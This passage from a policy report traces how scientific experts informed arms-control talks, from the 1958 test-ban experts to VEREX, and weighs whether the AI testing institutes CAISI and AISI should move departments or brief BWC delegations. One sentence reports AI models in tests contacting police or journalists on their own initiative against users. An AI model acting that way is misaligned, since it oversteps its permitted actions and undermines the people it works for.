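The scientists also argued about seismographs, and the Soviets dismissed the new American data partly because the instruments did not exactly match the specification in the 1958 report. According to Barth, no Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph and no American criticised it.

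But one of the Americans was making a case that hurt his own cause. Hans Bethe strongly supported arms control, yet he joined Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, in presenting a new theory about how a country could hide a test. According to the theory, a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, so that a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima might escape detection. Fedorov ignored Bethe's support for arms control and asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent that.

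The experts never resolved the dispute, and the 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the American warnings about the difficulty of telling explosions from earthquakes turned out to be wrong. Better seismology might not have been enough for a full ban, though. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

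The quarrel did lasting harm to Soviet trust in Western experts, but other countries still listened to them. In 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and other American scientists went to Geneva to explain detection to delegates from eight countries that had just joined the talks. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that the Swedish delegate soon saw no "real or marked discrepancy" between American and Swedish views. But when the West proposed another meeting of scientists, the Soviets questioned the motives of those it had sent before. In 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspections were government employees trying to get spies into his country.

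By 1962 the two sides had also largely swapped arguments. The West now relied on the 1958 report to show that a ban needed international monitoring, and the Soviets claimed that scientific advances had made the report outdated.

### The seismologists' twenty years

Sweden proposed that governments let scientists study detection for as long as it took, rather than ask them to settle the terms of a ban in a few weeks. The Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Most of its members were seismologists, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019).

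Governments chose the experts, and the conference gave them the technical task of specifying an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events. Because the experts did not have to decide whether a test ban was desirable, governments that disagreed about a ban could still let their seismologists work together.

The group met often, and held its 28th formal session in 1989 (Conference on Disarmament, 1989). Its membership was also broad. At one session in the early 1990s, the Conference on Disarmament recorded experts from the Soviet Union, the United States, Iran, Pakistan, Egypt and Peru, among others. Seven countries that were not members of the conference, including Norway and New Zealand, also sent experts. The World Meteorological Organization, which had helped with the group's second experiment, sent two people.

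The group made progress by testing its own proposals. It ran its first technical test in 1984, reported the results in 1986, and published a new design for exchanging seismic data worldwide in 1989. It reported on a second test in March 1992, then began preparing a third. Its planners wanted to see whether countries could collect data rapidly under realistic operating conditions, according to *GSETT 3* (1994). The third test went into full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty.

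The experts reported directly to those diplomats. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994), which went to the committee working on a test ban, described the third test and its relevance to monitoring. In August 1996 the experts reported again on how the test related to the seismic part of the planned monitoring system. The negotiators could consider a network that already existed in experimental form, whereas negotiators in 1958 had been given only a proposed design.

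Ringdal (1996) judged seismology the best developed of the treaty's four monitoring methods and gave the group much of the credit. The other three methods detect radioactive material, low-frequency sound in the air and sound in the oceans. Ringdal was a Norwegian seismologist and so not a neutral judge, but later accounts agree with him. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the treaty's verification system back through the three tests to expert meetings that began in 1958.

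Another Norwegian, Svein Mykkeltveit, worked in the field long enough that he could explain to diplomats in the 2010s why seismologists had made a particular choice in the 1980s. He joined NORSAR, Norway's seismic research institute, in 1979 and became a delegate to the group in 1986. He organised planning for the third test and advised the Norwegian foreign ministry. From 1997 to 2019, according to NORSAR, he led technical work on verification at the organisation preparing for the treaty.

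The foreign ministry evidently valued this work. Its name appears with the institute's on the title page of NORSAR's *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1993), and the foreword stresses Norway's consistent support for the group.

Even this group could not make governments want a ban. It had worked for well over a decade before serious treaty talks began. The treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it, but governments went on building the monitoring system.

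### An American agency with its own experts

President Kennedy created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961, partly because diplomats could not handle the science alone. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Congress that disarmament involved "a wealth of technical, scientific, and military problems", many of them outside his department's normal concerns. Rusk's support for the agency is good evidence that the State Department lacked the necessary expertise, because cabinet members rarely argue for giving up some of their responsibilities.

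ACDA employed negotiators, lawyers and technical experts. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), it led American delegations to the Geneva disarmament conference, the UN disarmament committee and the NPT review conferences. A physicist with a new finding could therefore work for the same director as the ambassador who needed it. Other departments could still object to its use, but the finding did not first have to pass from a science ministry to a foreign ministry.

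The agency had lost much of its influence by the early 1990s. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* attributes this partly to other departments acquiring their own arms-control experts. ACDA kept an advantage in only a few areas, including multilateral diplomacy and chemical disarmament. Presidents Reagan and Bush had taken their most influential arms-control advice from people in the State Department.

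Critics saw no reason to keep a separate agency. The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* argues that the end of the Cold War had left the agency with a flawed mandate. The agency's position worsened after Republicans won the 1994 congressional elections. Stephen Ledogar, then the American ambassador to the disarmament conference, later described the agency as "under attack and crippled" in an interview published by ADST (2016), an oral-history association for diplomats.

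In October 1998 Congress authorised merging the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) into the State Department, and the merger took effect on 1 April 1999, according to the Office of the Historian's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control*. In an official statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the administration said that State would gain a "remarkable core of talent" and that ACDA could give up its independence because Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, strongly supported arms control. Her support was a poor guarantee because she left office less than two years later.

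Sceptics worried that career diplomats, drawn by attractive jobs in the new office, would replace the specialists. The Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* questions whether the office would keep the agency's institutional memory and technical knowledge. Witnesses at a 2008 Senate hearing described a substantial loss of both, according to The Foreign Service Journal.

One of the officials who had negotiated the merger came to a similar conclusion in the Arms Control Association's *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*. This official complains that the State Department had struggled to recruit and retain technical experts, and that it had become virtually impossible for the top arms-control official to tell the president anything that contradicted the secretary of state. A finding that was inconvenient for diplomacy could therefore fail to reach the president.

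The merger cannot explain all of the lost expertise. Expertise had been spreading to other departments before 1999, and the State Department reorganised its arms-control bureaus again after the merger. Several of the critics had also spent their careers defending the agency or its work. Still, they had a convincing explanation for why specialists would leave. According to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Reorganization, Then and Now*, whether a department can attract people with unusual technical skills depends on the senior grades and promotions it can offer. A weapons scientist in a department run by diplomats may have few senior posts to aim for.

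### Twenty-one ways to verify the Biological Weapons Convention

At their 1991 review conference, the BWC's parties asked an Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Any party could take part, and governments chose whom to send. The group met in Geneva four times between March 1992 and September 1993. Its *Report* (1993) identifies 21 potential measures.

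The experts assessed each measure against six criteria that the conference had set, and recorded what it could do and where it would fail. They also assessed some measures in combination. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they concluded that the measures could increase confidence in the treaty to varying degrees by making countries' activities more visible. But they agreed that governments could not rely on any single measure.

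VEREX concluded that every measure had some value but none was sufficient, which governments could use to support almost any position on verification. The seismologists had been able to improve a doubtful design and test it again, but VEREX ended after its fourth session.

The VEREX experts had left political questions to others, and a conference of the parties considered their report in September 1994, a year after they finished. The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994) notes that this was the first chance to combine political considerations with the findings.

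The parties then created a new group to draft proposals, possibly including a legally binding agreement. The group was told to consider the measures in the VEREX report "as appropriate", so it could ignore any of them. Its mandate asked for measures that were reliable and cost-effective but also as unintrusive as possible (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). These aims conflict, because inspectors learn most in the places that governments and companies would prefer to keep private.

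Some people worked on both VEREX and the negotiations in the BWC Ad Hoc Group. Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary had chaired a VEREX session, according to UNODA, and in 1996 he led the Ad Hoc Group's discussions on confidence-building and transparency. The group assigned other subjects to different negotiators, including definitions to Ali Mohammadi of Iran and compliance to Stephen Pattison of Britain.

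In 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and the talks collapsed, even though the negotiators had a channel for technical advice. All the parties had received the VEREX report, held a conference about it and written it into the mandate for the talks. The AI institutes have no comparable channel at the BWC today, and the VEREX experience suggests that creating one would not by itself bring agreement.

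### Porton Down and the Foreign Office

Britain has mostly relied on a few long-serving specialists. The Labour government established the Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit in the Foreign Office in January 1965, and its analysts still attend BWC meetings. The unit has always been small. Hansard (1973) records six staff at the start and four from 1968, and by 1998 only two were left.

These analysts worked closely with policymakers. The foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, said their studies were for those dealing with disarmament from day to day and could not be published because they contained confidential material (Hansard, 1965). By 1983 ministers were also stressing that the unit drew on experience outside government and published information about negotiations (Hansard, 1983).

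John Walker joined the unit in 1985 and retired as its head in 2020. He served on Britain's steering group and its technical subgroup during the negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to FPRI. After the text was finished, he represented Britain in expert groups working out how to verify it. He also helped lead work on an inspection manual for the nuclear test-ban treaty, according to RUSI's *Dr John R. Walker OBE*. Walker was in effect both an expert and a negotiator, so he often needed no briefing.

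The Ministry of Defence provided more of the money and laboratory science. In January 1998, ministers told Parliament that one of the ministry's divisions helped the Foreign Office develop arms-control policy, supplied part of the British negotiating team and paid for work at Porton Down on verifying the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The division's budget for 1996–97 was about £2.7 million, according to Hansard (1998), while the research unit's staff cost roughly £125,000. The comparison is rough because the division also paid for other things, including a military adviser in Vienna.

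Scientists at Porton Down could also demonstrate things that were hard to explain in a briefing paper. Towards the end of the Cold War, 13 Soviet visitors led by an ambassador went there to see equipment for destroying chemical weapons. The two teams discussed how to make, store and detect chemical agents, according to Chemistry World's *Russian and British teams discuss chemical warfare*. A British team was due to make a return visit. The exchange probably gave negotiators on both sides a better idea of what inspectors would need to see.

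These specialists' influence is hard to judge because the unit kept its studies secret, and no one outside the negotiating team could tell which parts of the British position came from Porton Down. But the record establishes that scientists and analysts were members of the team throughout the negotiations and didn't have to wait to be invited.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI testing?

| Advisers | When they became involved | Membership | Instructions | Data | Who received the advice |
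|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 experts | Weeks before formal talks | Temporary | Loose for the Americans, close for the Soviets | One underground test | Test-ban negotiators |
| Seismologists | Years before the treaty talks | Standing, for 20 years | A technical task | Three joint tests | Disarmament conference |
| ACDA | From 1961 onwards | Permanent staff | From within the US government | Government information | American delegations |
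| VEREX | Before the protocol talks | Four sessions | A technical task | Assessments against six criteria | Conference of the parties |
| British specialists | Before and during talks | Small permanent staff | From ministers | Partly secret | British delegation |

Only the seismologists had early involvement, standing membership, a clear task, shared data and an international body waiting for their advice. VEREX had most of these for a shorter time, and its work still did not lead to an agreement. Five cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, but the 1959 dispute suggests that experts need enough shared data before they write anything that diplomats will treat as final.

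Government instruction is the easiest of these conditions to meet for AI. AISI and CAISI are both parts of government, so ministers could in principle ask them for a test that would help with a particular treaty question. Ministers would have to limit how far they steered the testers toward a particular finding, or other countries would dismiss the results, as the Soviets dismissed Latter's theory.

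The international network of AI institutes has a standing membership and develops common methods, much as the seismologists did. But it is poorly placed to inform treaty talks, because it does not report to a disarmament conference and has no Russian or Chinese members. The Soviet Union took part in the seismologists' work, so Soviet diplomats could ask their own experts whether to believe the results.

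Given the turnover among CAISI's directors and the salaries that companies offer, some AI testers may not stay long enough to become as useful as Mykkeltveit or Walker. An adviser who leaves after two years will miss most of a treaty negotiation, and BWC review conferences are more than two years apart.

The institutes could still get involved early in the BWC's planned scientific mechanism, although they have had little visible part in designing it. The OPCW has a scientific board that could receive their advice on chemical weapons, but no equivalent treaty body exists yet for biological weapons.

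Shared data is by far the hardest condition to meet. In December 1958, American officials could decide in one meeting to show the Soviets their latest nuclear test results six days later, because their own government had run the tests. CAISI cannot do the same with an unreleased AI model. If it gave a company's confidential results to a rival government without the company's consent, the company might withhold its next model.

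Countries could check some claims about each other's nuclear tests without permission. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb underground in February 1962, the United States detected the test from abroad and announced it. By contrast, a foreign institute can properly examine a closed AI model's dangerous abilities only if the developer gives it access, which even British testers could not count on in 2026.

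Scientists could argue about Rainier for years because their recordings of the explosion stayed the same. An AI developer, however, may alter a model's safeguards or withdraw the model while diplomats are still discussing the test results, and an expert who doubts the finding may then be unable to repeat the test.

Seismologists could exchange recordings without revealing how to build a nuclear weapon, but AI testers have to withhold their most dangerous questions and answers.

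Open-weight models, such as the one the institutes' network used for its first joint test, avoid the problem of access because institutes in different countries can keep identical copies. These models lag behind the best closed ones, so the results would understate the latest risks. But Chinese, Russian, American and British experts could run the same harmless chemistry or biology test on the same model and check whether their results agreed before their diplomats had to rely on them.

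## Should the institutes move, or be linked to the delegations in another way?

The institutes should probably stay where they are, with shared staff and regular briefings to connect them to the officials who prepare for treaty meetings. Moving CAISI to the State Department would put American testers and diplomats under one secretary, but findings would still need most of the same clearances, and companies might share less with a department that negotiates with foreign governments. Writing CAISI into law would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing it without Congress, but would not require anyone to use its results.

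Members of Congress have proposed several changes to CAISI, mostly because they worry about cyber-attacks, money and political interference. Weapons treaties have played little part in these proposals. Press accounts of the main bills don't mention a duty to brief treaty delegations, so lawmakers would have to add one.

### Leaving the testers where they are

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that CAISI's success therefore depends on good relations with developers. The paper recommends that CAISI lead the government's work on AI risks while other agencies keep their own specialists. It would give CAISI more authority and money but does not propose moving it.

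Companies already have reasons to be careful about what they disclose. According to Egan and colleagues, lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because this might expose it to liability or regulation. A company that is open about a problem can also look worse than its rivals. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 often tried to contact the police or journalists in test scenarios where a user seemed to be doing something seriously wrong. In later tests, several other companies' models sometimes did the same.

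A company with these worries might share less with a department that could use a finding in a negotiation. If an American delegate told the BWC's parties that a particular American model helps beginners grow a virus, other governments might reasonably ask why they should let the company sell it in their countries.

Recruitment is another reason to leave CAISI where it is. The best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's 2025 budget request offered $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was advertising a similar job in November 2025 for $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. New recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, as the America First Policy Institute points out. CAISI would have these problems in any department, but some researchers who accept a pay cut to join a small technical office might not accept one to work for the military or for diplomats.

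There is also a scientific argument for leaving the institutes where they are. Testers who work mostly with unclassified information can publish their methods, so outsiders can find the mistakes. A finding from a measurement agency may also seem less like a negotiating position than one from a foreign ministry. The Soviet reaction to Latter's theory about hiding nuclear tests shows what can happen when the other side decides that a scientist has come to win an argument.

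But CAISI has already lost some of this independence. The administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments, and Lutnick told it to guard against foreign regulation of American companies. The America First Policy Institute wants it to "combat harmful foreign regulations" in international meetings, including at the United Nations. A Chinese or Brazilian diplomat who knew this would be unlikely to see CAISI as a neutral laboratory.

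The argument about trust also applies mainly while testing is voluntary. Companies would have much less choice of tester if Congress made them hand over their models. They have already agreed to let CAISI test models in classified environments with evaluators from other agencies, so they don't seem to object to security officials as such.

Keeping CAISI in NIST might not protect its weapons testing either. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports writing CAISI into law. But he told a House hearing that it should focus on "what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards that help industries adopt AI, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. If CAISI followed this advice closely, it might run fewer weapons tests and have less to tell a delegation.

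Britain provides some evidence of how a move affects an institute's access to companies' models. AISI left the science department for the prime minister's office in 2026, and in October it was testing Google's newest model. The threat to its access came from Washington rather than from the move. But companies might react differently if an institute moved to a defence or foreign ministry.

### Energy, War or State

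Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. Each would bring it closer to different people.

The Energy Department has the best claim on scientific grounds because it has the national laboratories, experience with secret weapons work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have put AI evaluation there from the start. In July of that year, Kratsios said the government had its own experts on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, who could help build and run tests in places such as the Energy Department.

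Energy also sent people to all three BWC meetings counted earlier, so a tester there would probably have a departmental colleague in Geneva.

But CAISI can already draw on Energy's laboratories through TRAINS, and IFP assumes that CAISI will develop many of its weapons-related tests with Energy or Homeland Security. Energy has the most expertise in nuclear weapons, and the NNSA already tests AI models for nuclear risks. A move to Energy would save some meetings between the two departments, but a finding would still have to pass from Energy to State before an ambassador could use it.

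An institute in the War Department could draw on the department's secret knowledge of weapons and the people trying to get them. But testing an AI model with questions about pathogens would arouse more suspicion abroad if a defence ministry did it, and American delegates might spend more time defending the tests than using the results.

Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed a partial version of this option. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 with a Republican co-sponsor, would require companies to give the NSA, which belongs to the War Department, access to certain powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the procedure:

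1. The company gives the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release.
2. The NSA has 30 days to look for serious cyber capabilities and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It may get another 30.
3. The company generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can release the model.
4. If the government doesn't finish in time, the company may go ahead anyway.

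The Commerce Department would write the regulations, in coordination with the NSA and others. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. He also wants to go further than President Trump's order of 2 June, under which companies may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

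Compulsory reviews would probably produce more complete evidence than CAISI can get through voluntary requests, but diplomats would have more trouble using it. An American diplomat with a clearance could read the NSA's conclusion in Washington but could not repeat it to the Brazilian chair of the Working Group. The review deadline could also make briefings a lower priority, because the company could release its model if the review were late, while a late summary for the State Department would have no legal consequence.

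Of the three departments, only State would put testers and negotiators under the same secretary. The head of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) office could ask for a test without going through Commerce, and testers could learn which questions delegates were arguing about. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) worked much this way for decades.

Moving CAISI to the State Department would remove only one clearance, the approval of the Commerce Department's leaders. In the constructed example, where each clearance has a 90 per cent approval rate, a finding that needs ten clearances has a 35 per cent chance of reaching the speaking notes. The move would raise that to 39 per cent. If CAISI stayed at Commerce and the administration let it publish the result, a drafter could skip the first four clearances, and the chance would rise to 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but publication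 would help more than the move at any approval rate below 100 per cent, because it removes four clearances instead of one.

State also found it hard to recruit and keep technical experts after it absorbed ACDA. AI engineers would have even more reason to leave, given what companies pay. Those who stayed would work for diplomats who needed particular results and might well discourage a test that could embarrass the American side.

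Congressional politics makes any of these moves less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction. The Science Committee, which oversees NIST, might similarly resist losing CAISI to a department that other committees oversee. Transformer judged in July that CAISI would not leave NIST any time soon, let alone move to another department.

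### A law, or an agency of its own

Congress is much closer to giving CAISI a legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, has led the effort in the House. He argues that it's unhealthy for every new administration to set up a new agency, and that the work needs continuity.

The table includes the main bills that would affect who tests AI models, with their status at the last report.

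| Proposal | Where testing would sit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI, still in NIST | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, outside NIST but still in Commerce | Published as a draft in June, then split into smaller bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI in NIST, with a study of moving it | Passed by the House Science Committee in June |
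| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors, with emergency powers for the commerce secretary | Introduced in July; one author is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under Commerce regulations | Introduced in November |

The Future of AI Innovation Act is the Senate's proposal to write CAISI into law. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it on 26 February, and a Senate committee had approved an earlier version in 2024, according to MeriTalk. The bill would also require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would share facilities for testing the capabilities and limits of AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. This would give CAISI access to some of the Energy Department's resources without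 moving it.

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more ambitious proposal, the draft Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would allow CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. One section would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license independent organisations to audit advanced models. Companies would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations, according to Transformer.

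CAISI is now a tester that companies can refuse to work with, but under the draft it would decide who may audit them. Its legal authority could make up for some loss of goodwill, but Congress would weaken the best argument for keeping CAISI in NIST, which is that companies trust it because it doesn't regulate them.

The draft also overrode many state AI laws, which cost it Democratic support, and as a single bill it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters therefore split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven bills had cleared the Science Committee but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

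One of the smaller bills is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the committee approved unanimously. It would write CAISI into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and require a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into its own agency within the department. Both options leave CAISI in Commerce, so the study need not cover a move to Energy, War or State. The study would also cover whether CAISI needs more powers and money. It could usefully identify who needs CAISI's results and isn't getting them, since the answer might be a reason to change CAISI's duties instead of its location.

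The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that keeps such bills within a spending ceiling.

Twenty million dollars is less than the $26 million IFP thinks a minimal CAISI would need, and far below the $59.2 million Egan and colleagues recommend. The centre would be safer but still too small for much work with diplomats. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this much money CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

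A law alone would not give CAISI influence, as ACDA's decline showed. For treaty delegations, the specific duties the law assigned to CAISI would matter more than its legal status. If the law required CAISI only to evaluate models, its director could comply fully without speaking to any diplomats.

A fully independent agency would be freer from Commerce's interest in promoting the industry. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

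An independent agency could publish an awkward finding without asking the commerce secretary. But it would start without CAISI's relationships with companies unless it took over CAISI's staff and agreements. It would also still need an invitation to contribute to State's briefs. ACDA could bring its own experts to negotiations because it also led many American delegations. The new proposals would create an agency to make AI safer at home, and a president would probably not let it negotiate treaties as well.

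#### Will any of this pass?

Obernolte told Saxena in September that the bills might come to a vote as one package in December. House Republicans still hoped in late November to pass the legislation before 3 January 2027, when a new Democratic majority takes over, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

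Democrats will also control the Senate, but Trump will still be able to veto their bills. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. One reason for the split, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), is that the original version would have prevented states from adding certain rules, while Trahan's new outline would let them keep stricter ones.

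Codification has a better chance than most of these ideas, because the White House supports it and no member of the Science Committee voted against it. The new majority could pass something similar in 2027. Some senior Democrats also want the work to stay at NIST. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed that NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models.

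Members of Congress disagree more about who should have emergency powers, and two bipartisan bills would give them to different departments. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Whichever department gets these powers will have a strong claim on CAISI's time. If Commerce gets them, moving CAISI elsewhere would separate the testers from the official most likely to need an urgent answer from them.

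#### Britain's plans

In November 2024, Peter Kyle said he intended to legislate to make the British institute an arm's-length body, which works at some distance from ministers. Two years later it is still a directorate.

A statutory AISI could more easily resist a minister who disliked its findings, and it might be more credible abroad. It might also lose some of its access to the prime minister. Parliament could give AISI legal protection and still let it work with officials every day, but would have to write this into the law. An explicit right to share findings with the FCDO and the Ministry of Defence would help a delegation more than describing AISI as "arm's-length".

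### Adding links

The remaining option is to leave the institutes in their current ministries and give arms-control officials better ways to reach them. Governments could do most of this without new laws.

Lending staff would be the easiest first step. State could send someone from its BWC office to CAISI for a year to learn how the tests work and which results diplomats could use. IFP suggests such loans, called details in the US government, to add staff to CAISI temporarily, and the home agency can keep paying the salary. Sending a CAISI employee to State would be harder, because one person is 3 to 5 per cent of CAISI's staff. It would also cost a little over 2 per cent of CAISI's current budget, based on IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee.

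American agencies can also buy work from one another under the Economy Act, which IFP mentions as a way for other agencies to pay CAISI for evaluations. The State Department could use it to commission a test on a specific treaty question, such as whether a widely available model helps beginners with a procedure that worries the OPCW's advisers. CAISI would get some money, and the State Department would get an answer to its own question, which a committee seat or a summary of old results would not guarantee.

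A seat on TRAINS would let diplomats from the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation hear about tests before they begin. It would not guarantee them access to models or results, as CISA found with Mythos. To get much use from the seat, the bureau would need a written promise that it could see relevant results.

An institute scientist on the delegation would help most when another country challenged a figure. But AI is part of only one of the seven topics in the BWC Working Group, so the scientist could spend days listening to discussions of other matters, such as trust funds. It would be more sensible for someone from the institute to attend on the days set aside for science and be available by phone for the rest of the session. The scientific advisers from Dstl and the Energy Department who already attend could learn enough about AI testing to answer the easier questions.

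The most useful link is probably a requirement that the institute brief the delegation by a fixed date before each meeting. The America First Policy Institute has proposed something similar for CAISI, which would send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to cabinet secretaries, the national security adviser, the director of national intelligence and the leaders of some congressional committees. The secretary of state would therefore receive it. The report would cover AI development and competition with rivals such as China, but CAISI could add a few pages on weapons risks.

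The timing of a briefing matters more than its length, because evidence requested after the Chair issues his draft would probably come too late. A briefing due two months before each meeting would leave time to ask follow-up questions and get useful sentences cleared. It should have an unclassified part that delegates can quote. It should also include results that show little or no uplift, because diplomats who hear only alarming findings will misjudge the risk.

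Egan and colleagues also suggest that the White House science office and the National Security Council jointly lead a working group on AI and national security, which would report regularly to Congress. If the State Department belonged to it, the group could settle disputes about what a delegation may say, because a White House official can sometimes overrule the Pentagon, which a friendly contact at CAISI can't do.

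Britain could do all this with fewer people, because AISI could brief the FCDO and the Ministry of Defence together at their joint arms-control centre. AISI's work with the Home Office on crime would be a good model.

Links are vulnerable because they depend on people who change jobs, and a new secretary can easily end them. An overworked director might also fulfil a duty to brief by sending the same two vague pages every year. Congress or ministers could guard against this by requiring each briefing to answer the delegation's written questions. But even a bad briefing would cost less than moving an institute, and officials could correct it before the next meeting.

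### Would better briefs change the outcome?

All these options assume that delegations lack evidence they could use, which is partly true. IFP argues that much of the public information about advanced AI circulates among experts but not among government agencies. The State Department's AI event at the BWC in December 2025 had to start with the basics. Delegates are now designing a permanent science mechanism, and someone who knew AISI's uplift results could give them good reasons to put AI first on its agenda.

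The opposing view is that delegations could have excellent briefs and still agree on very little. The disputes that remained after August 2026 concerned sanctions, export controls, payments into a trust fund, legally binding verification and how to choose experts, and an AI test could not settle any of them. Better evidence from uplift studies or AISI would not have addressed the United States' objection to the words "geographical representation" or Russia's reasons for reducing the 2025 annual meeting to a formality. The earlier talks on verification failed despite the VEREX report.

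Secrecy imposes another limit. The most persuasive finding would name the model, the pathogen and the step the model helped with, which are the details companies and security officials most want to withhold. Closer ties between CAISI and the State Department would let more American diplomats see these details, but would not let Russian or Iranian diplomats check them.

Some of the bills that would strengthen CAISI could make this worse. The Great American AI Act draft would have had the Energy Department and NIST lead American work on international AI standards, with "like-minded governments" and without China. The Future of AI Innovation Act would exclude China from coalitions on AI standards unless it met certain trade conditions. The commercial and security reasons for this are understandable, but China can block a decision at the BWC, and its delegates are unlikely to accept evidence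 from a method that Chinese scientists did not help develop.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that he plans a bill to let American AI companies, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measurements, testing protocols and ways to verify results. This work might improve the evidence at treaty meetings more than moving CAISI to any other department would, because the Chinese side could trust some of the measurements.

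The sceptics have the better argument on formal treaty decisions. AISI's biology results had been public for months before the August 2026 session, and any delegate could have quoted them without AISI's clearance, yet Guthrie's reports don't record anyone doing so. If a shortage of evidence were the main problem, delegates should have used what was already public. Supporters of better links can fairly reply that a public report is of little use until somebody explains it and puts a sentence in the brief, which is the job they want to create. But that means delegations lack an interested official, who need not work in the same department as the testers.

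Better briefs could matter more where a single opponent can't block a decision, because fewer people have to agree. A delegation can change its own priorities or nominate a better candidate for an expert committee. The OPCW's director-general can ask his advisers to study a problem, and a government can change its own export controls.

Future events could show which view is closer to the truth. If a government started regular briefings and its delegation then changed its position, citing a test result, while its leaders and alliances stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the delegation had lacked information. It would be further evidence if France, which has the closest arrangement, began making more specific and better supported proposals on AI than Britain. Interviews with former delegates would also be useful, especially if several said they had wanted a figure during a negotiation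 and had not known whom to ask.

The sceptics' case would become stronger if well-briefed delegations made detailed statements about AI and the same governments still blocked the same paragraphs for the same reasons. It would be stronger still if everyone accepted a result, perhaps from a joint test of an open model by British, American, Chinese and Russian scientists, and the text did not change. If such a result instead quickly led to agreement on a study or a warning, that would show that the lack of shared evidence had been a real obstacle.

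Britain could start testing a link between AISI and its delegation before the 2027 BWC Review Conference. AISI would brief the delegation two months ahead and keep one scientist on call, and the delegates would record each time they used a finding and how others responded. One conference couldn't settle whether the institutes should move or be linked in another way, because so much else affects what governments agree. But officials would at least learn whether delegates used the material, and the test would take only a few weeks' work.
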